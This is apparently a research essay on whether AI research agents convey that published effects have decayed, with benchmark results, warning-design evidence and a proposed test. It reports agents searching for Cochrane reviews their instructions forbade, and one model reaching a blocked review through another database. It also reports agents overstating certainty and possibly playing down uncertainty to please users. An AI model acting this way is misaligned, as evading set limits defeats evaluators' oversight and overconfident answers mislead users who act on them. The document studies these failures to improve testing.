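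Reading the full documents takes about 117,000 tokens (word fragments) per report for Luna and 324,000 for Sonnet 5. A shorter input may be enough. When the researchers asked the models to revise their finished reports using only the quotations from SmoothScore's two searches, scores on an expert-written checklist of report quality rose by 4.4 points for Luna and 12.0 for Sonnet 5, compared with 4.1 and 9.7 with the full documents. The checklist didn't measure overstatement, but the result suggests that an agent could run its own skeptical search before it answers the manager.

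### EvidenceAgentBench and the wording of certainty

Medicine has a standard for wording, which makes it easier to detect wording that is too strong or too weak. Cochrane's reviewers use the GRADE system to rate how far readers can trust a body of evidence, from high certainty through moderate and low to very low. Certainty is separate from the size of an effect, so reviewers can be highly certain that a treatment makes almost no difference.

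Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, turned 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026 into 65 questions. Each names a group of patients, a treatment, a comparison and an outcome. Four open-weight agents searched two medical databases, read abstracts and answered every question three times, for 780 runs in all. A language model then marked each answer against a list of criteria:

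| Criterion | Points |
|---|---:|
| Correct direction of the effect | 3 |
| Estimate and confidence interval consistent with the review's | 2 |
| Certainty within one level of the review's | 2 |
| Wording that matches the certainty | 1 |
| A reason for any lower certainty, if the review's abstract gives one | 1 |
| At least two relevant sources that the agent retrieved | 2 |
| Harms, or a second outcome | 1 |
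| Citing an invented or unretrieved source | −6 |
| Citing an irrelevant source as support | −4 |
| Overclaiming | −3 |
| Advising an individual patient, or straying from the question | −3 |
| Refusing to answer | −2 |

The score is the share of available points that remains after penalties:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\max(0,\ \text{points earned} - \text{penalties})}{\text{points available}}$$

To earn the wording point, an answer should state a high-certainty effect plainly, use "probably" or "likely" for moderate certainty and "may" or "might" for low certainty, and call very low-certainty evidence very uncertain. An answer that missed only this point would still score at least 0.9, because 10 to 12 points are available.

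The four agents averaged between 0.84 and 0.90, and they got the direction of the effect wrong or left it out in only 3% to 7% of runs. Their wording missed the required certainty more often than they failed any other criterion, in 19% of runs for the best agent and 33% for the two worst. In 92% of the runs that lost the wording point, the agent named an acceptable level of certainty but did not word the effect to match. For example, it might call the evidence low-certainty and then say that the treatment "makes little or no difference". The wording was wrong in 48% of runs on low-certainty questions, where a hedge was needed, and in 10% of runs on high-certainty ones.

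Of the answers with the wrong wording, 78% were too strong. Even when agents had read the review, 18% of their answers overstated the certainty. Overstated answers didn't always favour the treatment. Nearly half of them (92 of 202, including the runs described below in which Gumus hid the review) stated flatly that a treatment made little or no difference. A manager who read such a statement about reminders might drop a programme that works.

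Missing the review caused different errors. Answers failed (scored below 0.6) 2% of the time when the agent had read the review and 30% of the time when it had never retrieved it. One agent read a 2020 Cochrane review that was marked in its record as replaced by newer reviews, but didn't look for them. It reported low certainty, whereas the current review finds with high certainty that there is no difference.

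Gumus also ran a clean-room test on 40 of the questions, hiding the review that held the known answer, along with the rest of Cochrane's library, and blocking anything published after the reviewers' own search date. Average scores fell to between 0.32 and 0.57, partly because 43 of the 160 runs reached a message limit before giving an answer. An AI coder, Claude Opus 5.5, examined 17 of the failed answers and found that 10 understated the certainty and 2 overclaimed. The 10 weren't necessarily too cautious, since they accurately reported what the agent could find, which was less than the reviewers had.

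Agents still overclaim when no review exists, which is probably the manager's situation. Of the 11 passing clean-room answers that the same coder examined, 7 overclaimed. Among all clean-room answers with the wrong wording, 55% were too strong. One answer called the evidence high-certainty where the review found the effect very uncertain, yet scored 0.75 because it gave a lower grade further down. An overall pass is therefore weak evidence that the opening sentence, which a busy reader may rely on, isn't too confident.

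These results are provisional. Gumus drafted the criteria from the reviews' abstracts with help from an AI assistant. Physicians are now reviewing the criteria, but the results don't yet reflect any of their decisions, and no physician has graded an answer. Two judge models from different developers marked the wording wrong in 26% and 28% of answered runs, so the result doesn't depend on one judge. But both applied the same unreviewed criteria, and the physicians may decide that a plain "little or no difference" is acceptable for low-certainty evidence. All four agents ran on a laptop, so the leading commercial systems might do better or worse.

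### Can a model grade the evidence itself?

In most of these cases, the agent could copy the grade from a review. For the manager's question, it might have to judge the strength of the evidence without a grade to copy. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested 22 open-weight models on short clinical claims, each with an evidence grade from high to very low. When asked for the grade, the typical model named the right one 22% of the time, and its answers were practically uncorrelated with the true grades (−0.03).

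Tayebi Arasteh also trained a simple classifier on each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a claim. The classifiers typically chose the right grade 47% of the time, and their scores correlated with the true grades at 0.37. The models therefore encode some information about the strength of the evidence that their stated grades don't reflect.

The classifiers trained on activations seem to detect the vocabulary that goes with each grade rather than the strength of evidence in general. The 47% accuracy is lower than the 49% that always answering "low" would have achieved, since 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had that grade. The correlation is better evidence of a real signal, but a classifier that used only the words and letter patterns in each claim did better than the ones trained on activations. When Tayebi Arasteh tested the activation classifiers on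 a grading system they hadn't seen in training, they did no better than chance.

The comparison with the models' own answers is also uneven, since the classifiers learned from more than 14,000 graded claims while the models saw at most eight examples. About 96% of the grades came from ranking individual trials by an automatic score for risk of bias, and even an expert would struggle to guess that score from one sentence. The study is still a good reason not to ask a model to grade a claim from its wording alone. The agent should take the grade from a review or work it out from the studies' design, size and agreement with one another.

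### Number, certainty and scope in one answer

The four audits of wording and grading compared the models' output with different standards, and none of them covered all three errors:

| Audit | Standard | Number | Certainty | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Chin-Yee | The text being summarised | No | Indirectly, through recommendations | Yes |
| Singha Roy and colleagues | The documents the agent cited | Only if those documents conflict with it | Yes, overstatement only | Yes |
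| Gumus | The newest Cochrane review | Yes, but not whether it was too large | Yes, in both directions | Not until physicians approve the criteria for it |
| Tayebi Arasteh | An evidence grade for each claim | No | Yes, the stated grade | No |

None of them measured decay itself. Gumus came closest by checking the estimate, which was missing or wrong in 13% to 17% of runs. But it compared the estimate with the review's own pooled estimate, so an agent that copied an inflated average would get full marks. Eleven of the 65 questions come from reviews whose earlier version reached a different conclusion, and questions like these could be used to test for outdated claims.

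Hedging doesn't correct a number that is too large. Someone who reads "Reminders may raise attendance by 8 points" will assume that 8 is the likely gain if reminders work at all, when 2 would be a better guess. The agent should correct the number first, then choose the wording for the corrected claim. Its answer to the manager might read: "Text reminders will probably raise attendance a little, perhaps by 1 to 3 points. The 8-point gain you may have seen comes from one trial, which counted bookings among clinic patients who had agreed to receive texts."

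## Deciding when to warn a user who will act

After correcting a number, an agent still has to decide how much to tell the user about the correction. Suppose the investor asks about a strategy that earned 6% a year in a well-known paper. The agent could answer only "about 2.5% a year", or it could also warn that the published effect has probably shrunk. A simple policy would be to add this warning whenever a user plans to act on a published effect.

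### Why warn by default

The investor bears the loss if the estimate is too high, while the company that supplies the agent usually doesn't. Reading the sources would offer some protection, but a list of citations seems to reassure people whether or not the citations are sound. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans search results on nine questions about public affairs. Adding reference links to AI-generated answers raised people's trust in them, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. People who trusted the AI results more clicked on them more but spent less time on them.

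An investor with savings at stake may check the agent's answer more carefully. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which people scrutinised models' answers only when a mistake would have serious consequences. But reading the paper the agent cited wouldn't help the investor much, because it contains the same 6% and the investor can't learn from it what the agent missed or left out. The case for a default flag therefore applies to careful users too.

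### Objections and replies

An average discount may not fit any individual effect. In the online psychology experiments described earlier, the overall retained share of 0.45 fell between effects that had largely held up and effects that had almost vanished. But leaving the published number unchanged amounts to assuming a retained share of 1, which was further from both groups than 0.45 was. The agent can also give a range, and it should drop the average as soon as it finds a replication of the specific study.

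The user or the source may already have discounted the effect. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people who run nudge trials to guess the government average, they came fairly close. A manager that experienced who reads "expect much less than this" might discount an already realistic estimate. The same could happen if the agent warns about an average that a meta-analysis has already corrected for publication bias. The agent can prevent most of this double discounting by stating the figure it started from and any corrections already in it.

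Flags can also lead people to dismiss real effects. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges in a task where people decided whether to accept answers. When the researchers hedged every wrong answer and no correct ones, acceptance of wrong answers fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of correct answers fell from 79% to 74%, a difference that chance could explain. A perfect flag would work this way, but only 36 wrong answers received a hedge. In a second version, the researchers used an automatic measure of uncertainty to place the hedges, and the misplaced ones made people doubt correct answers.

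A warning can limit this harm by questioning only the size of the effect, because the direction of a significant result is usually right. An agent that just sounds doubtful in general would worsen an existing fault, because most of the failed clean-room answers that EvidenceAgentBench examined already understated the certainty.

Finally, *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of live warnings about chatbot risks, cites research in which users paid less and less attention to repeated security warnings. It recommends giving priority to concerns with serious consequences. An agent could do this by flagging an effect only when shrinkage might change the user's decision.

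Flagging only some effects can also mislead, because people may take silence as approval. In the second version of the hedging experiment, acceptance of the wrong answers that received no hedge rose from 56% to 62%, though a change that small may be chance. An agent that has checked for decay and found that it doesn't affect the decision should therefore briefly say so.

### The break-even rule

To find out whether shrinkage could change a decision, the agent can work out how much of the published effect the user needs:

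$$\text{retained share needed} = \frac{\text{costs} + \text{required net gain}}{\text{published effect}}$$

Suppose the investor's costs are 2% a year and the strategy is worthwhile only if it earns at least 1% after costs. It must then return at least 3% before costs, which is half the published 6%. The 26% decline that McLean and Pontiff found before publication would leave 4.44%, which is enough, but the 58% decline they found after publication would leave only 2.52%, which is too little. An investor who knew only the published 6% would go ahead without realising that the decision was close.

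With other costs, the same flag may make no difference:

| Annual costs | Share needed | Net return at published 6% | After 26% decline | After 58% decline | What a flag changes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 5.50% | 3.94% | 2.02% | Nothing, since the strategy passes either way |
| 2% | 0.50 | 4.00% | 2.44% | 0.52% | Possibly the decision |
| 4% | 0.83 | 2.00% | 0.44% | −1.48% | The decision, since only the published figure passes |
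| 5.5% | 1.08 | 0.50% | −1.06% | −2.98% | Nothing, since even the published figure fails |

The warning affects the decision when costs are between about 1.5% and 5%. Below that range, the strategy still meets the 1% target after a 58% decline. Above it, the investor should reject the strategy based on the published figure alone. If the agent doesn't know the investor's costs, it can ask for them or give the cost level at which the answer changes.

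When the range straddles the break-even point, a warning that simply scares the investor off can do more harm than no warning. With costs of 2%, the strategy beats the target by 1.44 points after the smaller decline and misses it by 0.48 after the larger one. Someone who cares only about the average result should go ahead if the smaller decline has more than a 25% chance:

$$\frac{0.48}{1.44 + 0.48} = 0.25$$

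For a paper that came out long ago, though, the larger decline deserves much more weight than the smaller one. Both are also averages over many strategies, and a single strategy can easily fall outside the range between them. If the investor trades only large companies and the strategy has shrunk to 15% of its original size, as Chen and Welch's median did for those companies, it would earn 0.9% before costs and miss the target even with costs of 0.5%. An agent can conclude that a flag changes nothing only if the range of declines it considers reflects what the investor can actually trade.

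The rule also works for the manager, whose estimates ranged from about 20 more staff at the health check to the 240 implied by the published effect. Suppose the company values each extra attendance at $50 and the reminders cost $1,500 in fees and staff time. The manager then needs 30 more people to attend, an eighth of the published effect. That number falls within the range of estimates, so the decision depends on how far the effect has shrunk. If the reminders cost only $300, six more people would cover the cost, and the manager could send the reminders without knowing the size of the shrinkage.

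### How people respond to warnings

US fund advertisements already have to carry a line close to a general decay flag, "past performance does not guarantee future results". *Persistence is futile* (Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton, 2021) tested it on 1,600 people, who each chose 60 times between two simulated funds. The funds had the same expected return before fees, so the cheaper one was always the better bet. In two of the three experiments, a third group saw a different warning, that some people go by past performance but low-fee funds do best in future. The table shows how often people chose the cheaper fund.

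| Participants and type of fund | No warning | Standard warning | Warning that recommends low fees |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Experienced investors, index funds | 86.4% | 83.5% | Not tested |
| Experienced investors, active funds | 79.2% | 78.4% | 91.0% |
| Inexperienced investors, index funds | 65.9% | 66.3% | 89.4% |

The standard warning made no significant difference overall, and people with little financial knowledge tended to make worse choices when they saw it. The alternative helped a lot, probably because it gave people something better to base their choice on. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier test of the standard warning, *Worthless Warnings?* (Mercer, Palmiter and Taha, 2010), as showing that it didn't help people avoid high fees.

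In seven experiments reported in *Fooled by Success*, Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen (2021) found that investors understood the standard warning but misapplied it, and still preferred funds with a long run of rising returns. A blunter warning worked if it directly addressed the belief that such runs continue. *Needed*, a summary from USC Marshall, one author's university, recommends telling investors that past performance is irrelevant.

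An agent shouldn't copy that wording. A fund's past returns may be almost useless for predicting its future ones, but a published effect usually retains some value, and 2.5% a year is still relevant to an investor with low costs. The closest equivalent to "choose low fees" is an adjusted number that the investor can use instead of the 6%.

Warnings about AI in general also do little to help people decide when to rely on it. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, had 500 people look at chatbot answers to health questions. A comparison group saw only the usual line that AI can make mistakes. The others first went through cards describing specific risks, with examples. They trusted AI for health information less than the comparison group did (2.73 against 3.13 on a five-point scale), but were no more confident about when to rely on it (3.85 against 3.97).

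Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Explaining how models make such errors had no significant further effect. This suggests that a decay flag is more useful if it gives a reason tied to the user's question than if it explains how AI systems work. The evidence is indirect, because Zhou and colleagues measured trust and confidence, not whether anyone made a better decision. Their participants also had to rate the importance of every card, so they probably read the cards more carefully than most people would read a flag.

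Li and Aral tried marking uncertain passages in colour. This reduced trust, clicks and reading time, which is worrying if the marks are meant to make people check. They conclude that showing a model's confidence lowers trust whether it is high or low. But one version marked only low-confidence passages and the other marked both kinds, so nobody saw high-confidence marks alone. Lower trust may also be the right response to a doubtful answer, and the experiment didn't measure whether people's beliefs became more accurate.

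Other experiments have had better results. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites studies in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people more likely to check an answer and less likely to rely on a wrong one. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), some participants used marks on individual words to decide what to verify. Others complained that they couldn't tell how the system had arrived at its level of certainty. The agent should therefore attach a flag to the number it concerns and explain where the adjustment comes from.

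### How people respond to ranges

An agent can probably give a numerical range without losing much of the user's trust. Across five studies, *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* found that people noticed when a figure came with explicit uncertainty. Their trust in the figure fell only slightly, mainly when the uncertainty was in words rather than numbers. But people didn't register any uncertainty when the only clue was a word such as "about" or "estimated", so the investor probably wouldn't read "about 2.5%" as a warning.

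Some readers react badly to ranges. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, reports that, depending on the study, 8% to 20% of participants saw ranges as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence, while 25% to 49% saw them as a sign of honesty and competence. According to *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, the evidence on whether very wide ranges lower trust is mixed, and reactions differ between countries. These studies mostly concerned official statistics and health risks, so an investor might react differently to a range of returns.

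### Does a stated decision change the answer?

A user who writes "I'm putting $20,000 into this" needs a more careful answer than someone who is just curious, but agents might give a less careful one. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* suggests that models may play down uncertainty because developers train them to please users, and someone about to act may seem to want a clear recommendation. To test this directly, researchers could ask an agent the same question with and without the stated decision and compare the effect sizes it reports. None of the studies below did this.

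*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) examined a similar problem. It asked 12 leading models questions whose answers nobody could know, such as whether a share would close higher in ten trading days. Each model could give a probability, search the web or decline to answer. Models gave a probability 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, 14.8% when they also saw two past prices and 54.0% when they saw a full panel of market indicators. In a related experiment, a panel of invented numbers had about the same effect as a real one.

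In every prompt, the model was an analyst's assistant and a client asked the question. Aggarwal varied the data shown but not whether the client planned to act, so we can't tell from the study whether a stated plan to act changes the answers. The 54.0% is less alarming than it looks because it counts any probability as a commitment, even one close to 50%. Only 7.5% of the answers with the full panel were at least 15 points away from 50%. Models differed greatly. In the experiment with invented numbers, four of the 12 never gave a probability, three nearly always did, and the three most affected by the panels all came from one developer.

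When Aggarwal told the models to judge first whether the question was answerable, the 54.0% fell to 10.2%. An equally long instruction to be thorough only reduced it to 47.6%. People who build literature-review agents could add a similar step, so that before answering the investor, the agent checks whether it can tell from the evidence it has found what the strategy will earn from now on. Nobody has tested whether this makes agents report smaller effects or qualify them better.

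In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same trial abstracts with positive and negative versions of a question, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" The two answers agreed on the direction of the evidence 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% when the models answered the positive version twice. Some questions began "I need to decide quickly", but both versions in the pair did, so the comparison measures the effect of positive or negative wording, not the effect of having a decision to make.

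Yun and colleagues also ran conversations in which the user moved from asking about a treatment to announcing a choice. Agreement was 70.7% in these conversations, against 78.4% for repeated positive versions, and the gap generally widened as the conversations went on. The gap could be a response to the user's decision or to the user pressing the same view for several turns. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) has a similar limitation for this purpose, because the user is already considering an investment or a treatment in all of its example prompts, which describe a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of failure.

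The most suggestive evidence is a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues, as cited in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. If that also holds for published effects, users with more at stake would be less likely to get an explanation. Until someone tests this directly, developers would do better to trigger flags with the break-even calculation than to rely on the model's judgment about when to be careful.

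### Four designs and a model flag

The agent could warn the investor in several ways:

| Design | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | "Published returns often shrink." | Always true | Gives the investor nothing to calculate with, much like the standard fund warning |
| Warning with a reason | "Returns have probably shrunk because investors now trade on this paper." | Lets the investor judge whether the reason applies | Still gives no number |
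| Adjusted range beside the published figure | "Expect 2.5% to 4.4%, not the published 6%." | Shows what the agent changed, so nobody has to discount it again | The 6% may stick in the investor's mind |
| Adjusted figure alone | "Expect 2.5%." | Short, and a hurried reader sees only the better estimate | Hides the adjustment, and looks like a mistake to anyone who knows the paper |

No experiment has compared these four designs for published effects. The evidence on fund warnings and ranges favours the third design, with the reason from the second added. Putting the adjusted range first should help a hurried reader, who may take away only one number.

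For the investor with costs of 2%, the full flag might read:

> You can expect about 2.5% to 4.4% a year before costs, more likely the lower figure, instead of the published 6%. Similar strategies earned 26% less after the original data ended and 58% less after publication, partly because luck had raised the first results and partly because investors began trading on them. The 6% comes from buying and short-selling US shares of all sizes, so you may earn less if you trade only large companies. To cover your costs and reach your 1% target, you need at least 3% a year before costs, half the published return. I last looked for newer results on 4 December 2026 and found none for this exact strategy.

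The investor could act on the first sentence alone and use the rest to check it. If the agent finds recent returns for this strategy, it should give those instead of the general percentages and state the month the data end, since a search can turn up figures that stop two years earlier. For an investor with costs of 0.5% who can trade shares of all sizes, one sentence would be enough: "The return has probably fallen from the published 6% to between 2.5% and 4.4%, but at your costs it would still meet your target."

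## Testing whether an agent conveys decay

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have measured how often current agents write a flag like the investor's, or how often they wrongly flag an effect that has held up. An answer that repeats an inflated effect can get full marks on each of SmoothScore, EvidenceAgentBench and the retraction-aware score.

Other tests measure whether an agent can repeat a study. According to Ding and colleagues, these benchmarks check whether the agent's work satisfies a rubric, whether its output matches the original or whether the code runs. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), for example, has agents replicate 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences and awards partial credit at 3,128 checkpoints. An agent could do well on all of these and still tell the manager to expect 8 points.

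The closest proposal is Rodeski's, in the Quantpedia article on nine stock anomalies. Rodeski suggests giving an agent papers whose replication outcomes the testers know but the agent doesn't, then scoring whether it can tell which ones replicate. The nine papers in the article would make a poor test set. None of the anomalies survived in the later data, so an agent that always answered "won't replicate" would get a perfect score.

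### Scoring an answer fact by fact

A better test can build on SciConBench, which Hayoung Jung and colleagues released in June 2026 and describe in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*. By October the benchmark held 9,214 questions, each based on the stated objective of a Cochrane review. The reference answer is the reviewers' conclusion. A language model splits this conclusion and the agent's answer into atomic facts, statements that each contain one piece of information.

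Precision measures how well the review supports what the agent wrote, with a penalty for contradictions. Recall measures how much of the reviewers' conclusion the agent covered. F1 combines the two:

$$P = \frac{\text{supported facts}}{\text{facts in answer}}\left(1-\frac{\text{contradicted facts}}{\text{facts in answer}}\right), \qquad R = \frac{\text{reference facts covered}}{\text{reference facts}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

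Suppose an answer contains 20 facts, of which the review supports 10, contradicts 1 and doesn't address 9. Precision is 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.475. If the answer covers 3 of the 8 reference facts, recall is 0.375 and F1 is 0.42. F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so an agent can't score well by stating only the few facts it is sure of. An answer consisting of one correct fact would have a precision of 1 but an F1 of only 0.22.

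In the main experiment, the best agent under clean-room conditions was OpenAI's o3-deep-research, with an average F1 of 0.337. The reviews supported 45% of the facts in its answers, contradicted 6% and didn't address the rest. Its answers covered about 32% of the reference facts. The reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95 when the researchers submitted them as answers, so the scoring method itself lowers scores only slightly. But no independent expert took the test, and a good human summary in different words might score well below 0.95.

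### When the answer is already online

An agent with web access can often find the review that contains the answer and copy from it. The clean room is meant to prevent this by hiding Cochrane's reviews and later publications, as in EvidenceAgentBench. It also blocks any other page that mentions Cochrane or the review's title. The researchers used 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised them.

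The table shows F1 for some of the systems:

| System | No search | Open web | Clean room |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.298 | 0.469 | 0.320 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | Not tested | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| o3-deep-research | Not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 |

GLM-5.2's developer hasn't published the model's training cutoff, so its training data may include some of the reviews. All 12 systems tested in both conditions scored lower in the clean room, by 0.02 to 0.17. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.091 from searching the open web and lost almost all of that gain when the filter removed the review. Some of the drop may come from the filter also blocking harmless pages. In a hand check of 150 search and browsing outputs, about 7% of what it removed was legitimate.

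Telling agents not to look up a review doesn't reliably stop them. Jung reports in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* that agents searched for the Cochrane reviews even though their instructions prohibited it. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, recalled a review's permanent identifier and used it to fetch the article through another database, until the researchers blocked that route.

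However, an agent helping someone with a real question should open the review. The open-web score is the better guide when a good review exists, and the clean-room score is better when nobody has written one. A test of decay also needs both conditions, because an agent that finds and reports a failed replication has helped the manager but hasn't shown that it could recognise a doubtful effect without that evidence.

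### Consumer tools and newer models

The researchers also put the 268 questions to three tools that the public or doctors already use, with no pages blocked:

| Tool | F1 | Reference facts covered | Stated facts contradicted | Answers with a contradiction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Google AI Mode | 0.361 | 35% | 6.2% | 59% |
| Google AI Overview | 0.384 | 34% | 5.5% | 56% |
| OpenEvidence | 0.522 | 52% | 3.0% | 51% |

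The alarming figures in the last column depend heavily on answer length. OpenEvidence, which is designed for clinicians, gave answers with nearly 30 facts on average, against about 17 for Google's tools. If each fact had a 3% chance of contradicting a review, more than half of 30-fact answers would contain at least one contradiction. The researchers blame poor synthesis, since the reviews were available online. The scores alone can't confirm this, because a tool may have contradicted a review it never opened.

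SciConBench also has a dashboard that adds newly published reviews every month and tests recent models from seven leading labs in the clean room. The latest available release, from September 2026, covers 185 reviews. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest F1, at 0.411, followed by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 0.324. The other five models scored between 0.299 and 0.323. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest recall (0.481) but the lowest precision (0.264), and its F1 was 0.312. GPT-6.1 Sol's score is higher than the earlier 0.337, which suggests progress, although the two results come from different sets of reviews. The dashboard also keeps a fixed core set of questions so that researchers can tell whether scores rise because the models are better or because the questions are easier.

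None of these scores separately measures whether an agent conveys decay. Overstating an effect threefold may count as one wrong fact among 20. A correct warning about decay could even lower the score, because an explanation of why the original study was inflated counts as unsupported if the review doesn't mention it.

A test of decay also needs effects that later evidence strengthened, because an agent that expected every effect to shrink would be more likely to understate them. In one SciConBench answer, o3-deep-research cited two large trials and wrote that early surgery for bleeding in the brain brought no significant improvement. A newer Cochrane review concludes that surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths.

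### Can a language model mark the answers?

A full test would produce more than a thousand answers, too many for experts to mark by hand. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) examined whether language models can do the marking. They took research agents' working logs and final reports and had a model insert one known error into each, such as an unsupported claim or a badly chosen search. Two annotators confirmed that only the altered version contained the error. A judge model then scored both versions separately, and it passed only if it scored the original higher.

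The best judges passed the test for 45.7% of reasoning errors, 54.5% of errors in using tools and 47.5% of errors in final reports. Guessing the better of two versions would be right half the time, but this test also counts equal scores as failures. Qwen3-32B failed on all 140 reasoning errors, which suggests that it usually gave both versions the same score. The judges' main weakness may therefore be failing to notice errors, rather than preferring the versions that contain them.

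Judges did better when they scored each step or passage separately. With a list of criteria, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate on final reports was 32.5% when it scored the whole report and 56.9% when it scored passage by passage. Without the criteria, the passage-by-passage rate was 23.2%. Separate scoring especially helped with omitted evidence, the kind of error an agent makes when it leaves out a replication. Scoring the whole report worked better for problems such as drifting off topic.

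The inserted errors were deliberately small, and agents' own errors may be easier or harder to spot. Judges can also be much more reliable on narrower questions. SciConBench's judge, GPT-5.4 mini, decides whether a text supports a single fact. It agreed with doctors on 85% of its recall decisions and 70% of its precision decisions, about as often as two doctors agreed with each other (83% and 69%).

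Testers should therefore ask a judge to identify which number an answer gives the user to expect, whether it includes a warning that the published effect is probably larger than that number, and what reason it gives. They should never ask the judge whether the answer is good. They can check the judge with the method from *Time to REFLECT*, by deleting the warning from some good answers and seeing whether the judge detects the omission.

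### A test with 100 effects

1. Choose about a third of the effects from each field, and write the answer key before running any agent. Chauhan proposes a standard record for null results that would suit this purpose, with the hypothesis, method, outcome, effect size, confidence interval and source. Psychology can supply multi-laboratory replications, and machine learning can supply retests against tuned baselines.

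In finance, the test should use groups of similar anomalies rather than single ones. If an anomaly with the average t-statistic in McLean and Pontiff's data were followed for 13 more years, the standard error on its retained share would be about 0.4, too large to tell a share of 0.4 from one of 0.8.

2. Call an effect "decayed" if its retained share is 0.5 or less and "held up" if it is 0.8 or more. Leave out effects in between, and any whose later estimate is too imprecise to classify. Put disputed effects in a separate set. Chauhan uses ego depletion to show how an agent that finds only older studies could recommend a discredited idea, but that effect is still in dispute.

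3. Match the effects that held up to the decayed ones by field, age and sample size. Otherwise an agent could do well by flagging every old psychology study, without examining any of them.

4. Write two versions of each question that differ only in whether the user states a decision. Both could say that a reminder campaign pays for itself if it raises attendance by 5.2 points, and one could add, "I'm deciding on Monday whether to buy it." That break-even point is 65% of the published 8 points. Using 65% for every effect means that decay always matters to the decision, so an agent has no good reason to leave out the flag. It also means that the break-even point doesn't give away which effects decayed.

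5. Ask each version once on the open web and once in a clean room that hides every page reporting the later result. The clean room must hide successful replications as well as failed ones, or the agent could infer the outcome from what it can find. It should also hide news stories and blog posts about the result, which were the leaks that SciConBench's filter most often missed.

6. Repeat every question three times in a fresh session, which gives 1,200 answers per agent. The repeats show how often an agent changes its answer by chance. If it flags 48 decayed effects without a stated decision and 42 with one, the difference is informative only if it is larger than the usual variation between repeats.

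The clean room can't remove what a model learned in training. SciConBench solves this by using only results published after the training data end. That works here too, but testers must replace the effects as new models appear. Rodeski's proposal uses outcomes the testers have kept private, which can't leak. But nobody else can check the answer key until the testers publish it, and then they need a new set of effects.

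### What to count

In the open-web condition, the agent's search log shows whether it found the later study. Testers should record separately whether the study appeared in the search results, whether the agent opened it and whether the answer used it. They can then tell whether the agent needs a better search because it never finds replications, or better writing instructions because it finds them but leaves them out.

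The next measure is the effect stated in the answer divided by the later estimate. If the published gain is 8 points and the later estimate is 2.5, an agent that copies the 8 gets a ratio of 3.2, and one that says "about 2" gets 0.8. The ratio is unreliable when the later estimate is close to zero. For ego depletion, an agent that repeated the published 0.62 instead of the 0.04 from the first multi-laboratory replication would get 15.5, which would dominate the average. In such cases, testers can instead divide the difference between the stated effect and the later estimate by the published effect, which here gives (0.62 − 0.04) / 0.62, or 0.94.

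An agent can also give the right number without explaining that it differs from the published one. The ratio would be close to 1, but the answer would contain no decay flag. Testers should report how often this happens.

Finally, testers count missed flags (decayed effects with no flag) and false flags (flags on effects that held up). Suppose 60 of the 100 effects decayed and 40 held up, and the test compares three agents in one condition:

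| | Flags everything | Discriminates | Never flags |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Decayed effects flagged | 60 of 60 | 48 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Missed flags | 0 | 12 | 60 |
| False flags | 40 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Effects classified correctly | 60 | 82 | 40 |
| Decayed effects flagged, minus held-up effects flagged | 100% − 100% = 0 | 80% − 15% = 65 points | 0% − 0% = 0 |

The agent that flags everything catches 100% of the decayed effects, compared with 80% for the agent that discriminates, but flagging everything doesn't help the user tell which effects have decayed. In this set 60% of effects have decayed, so when every effect is flagged, the chance that a flagged effect has decayed is also 60%. With the agent that discriminates, the chance is 89% (48 of 54) for a flagged effect and 26% (12 of 46) for an unflagged one.

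Literature searches can also look better than they are. Al Kalbani and colleagues tested five AI tools against a human review of 102 articles. One tool cited all 18 of the most important articles, but only because it cited nearly everything.

F1 doesn't solve the problem, because it depends on how many of the effects have decayed. Applied to the flags, it gives 0.75 to the agent that flags everything and 0.84 to the one that discriminates, so it ranks them correctly but by a small margin. If 90 of the 100 effects had decayed and both agents flagged at the same rates as before, the agent that flags everything would win, 0.95 to 0.88. Subtracting each agent's flag rate for effects that held up from its rate for effects that decayed would still give 0 and 65 points. Testers should report both rates as well as the difference, since a missed flag may cost an investor far more than a false one.

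One hundred effects are enough to show whether an agent tells decayed effects from ones that held up at all, because the 65-point difference has a standard error of about 8 points. Within a single field, with about 20 decayed effects and 13 that held up, the standard error rises to about 13 points. A developer would need several times as many effects to learn whether the agent serves the engineer as well as the investor.
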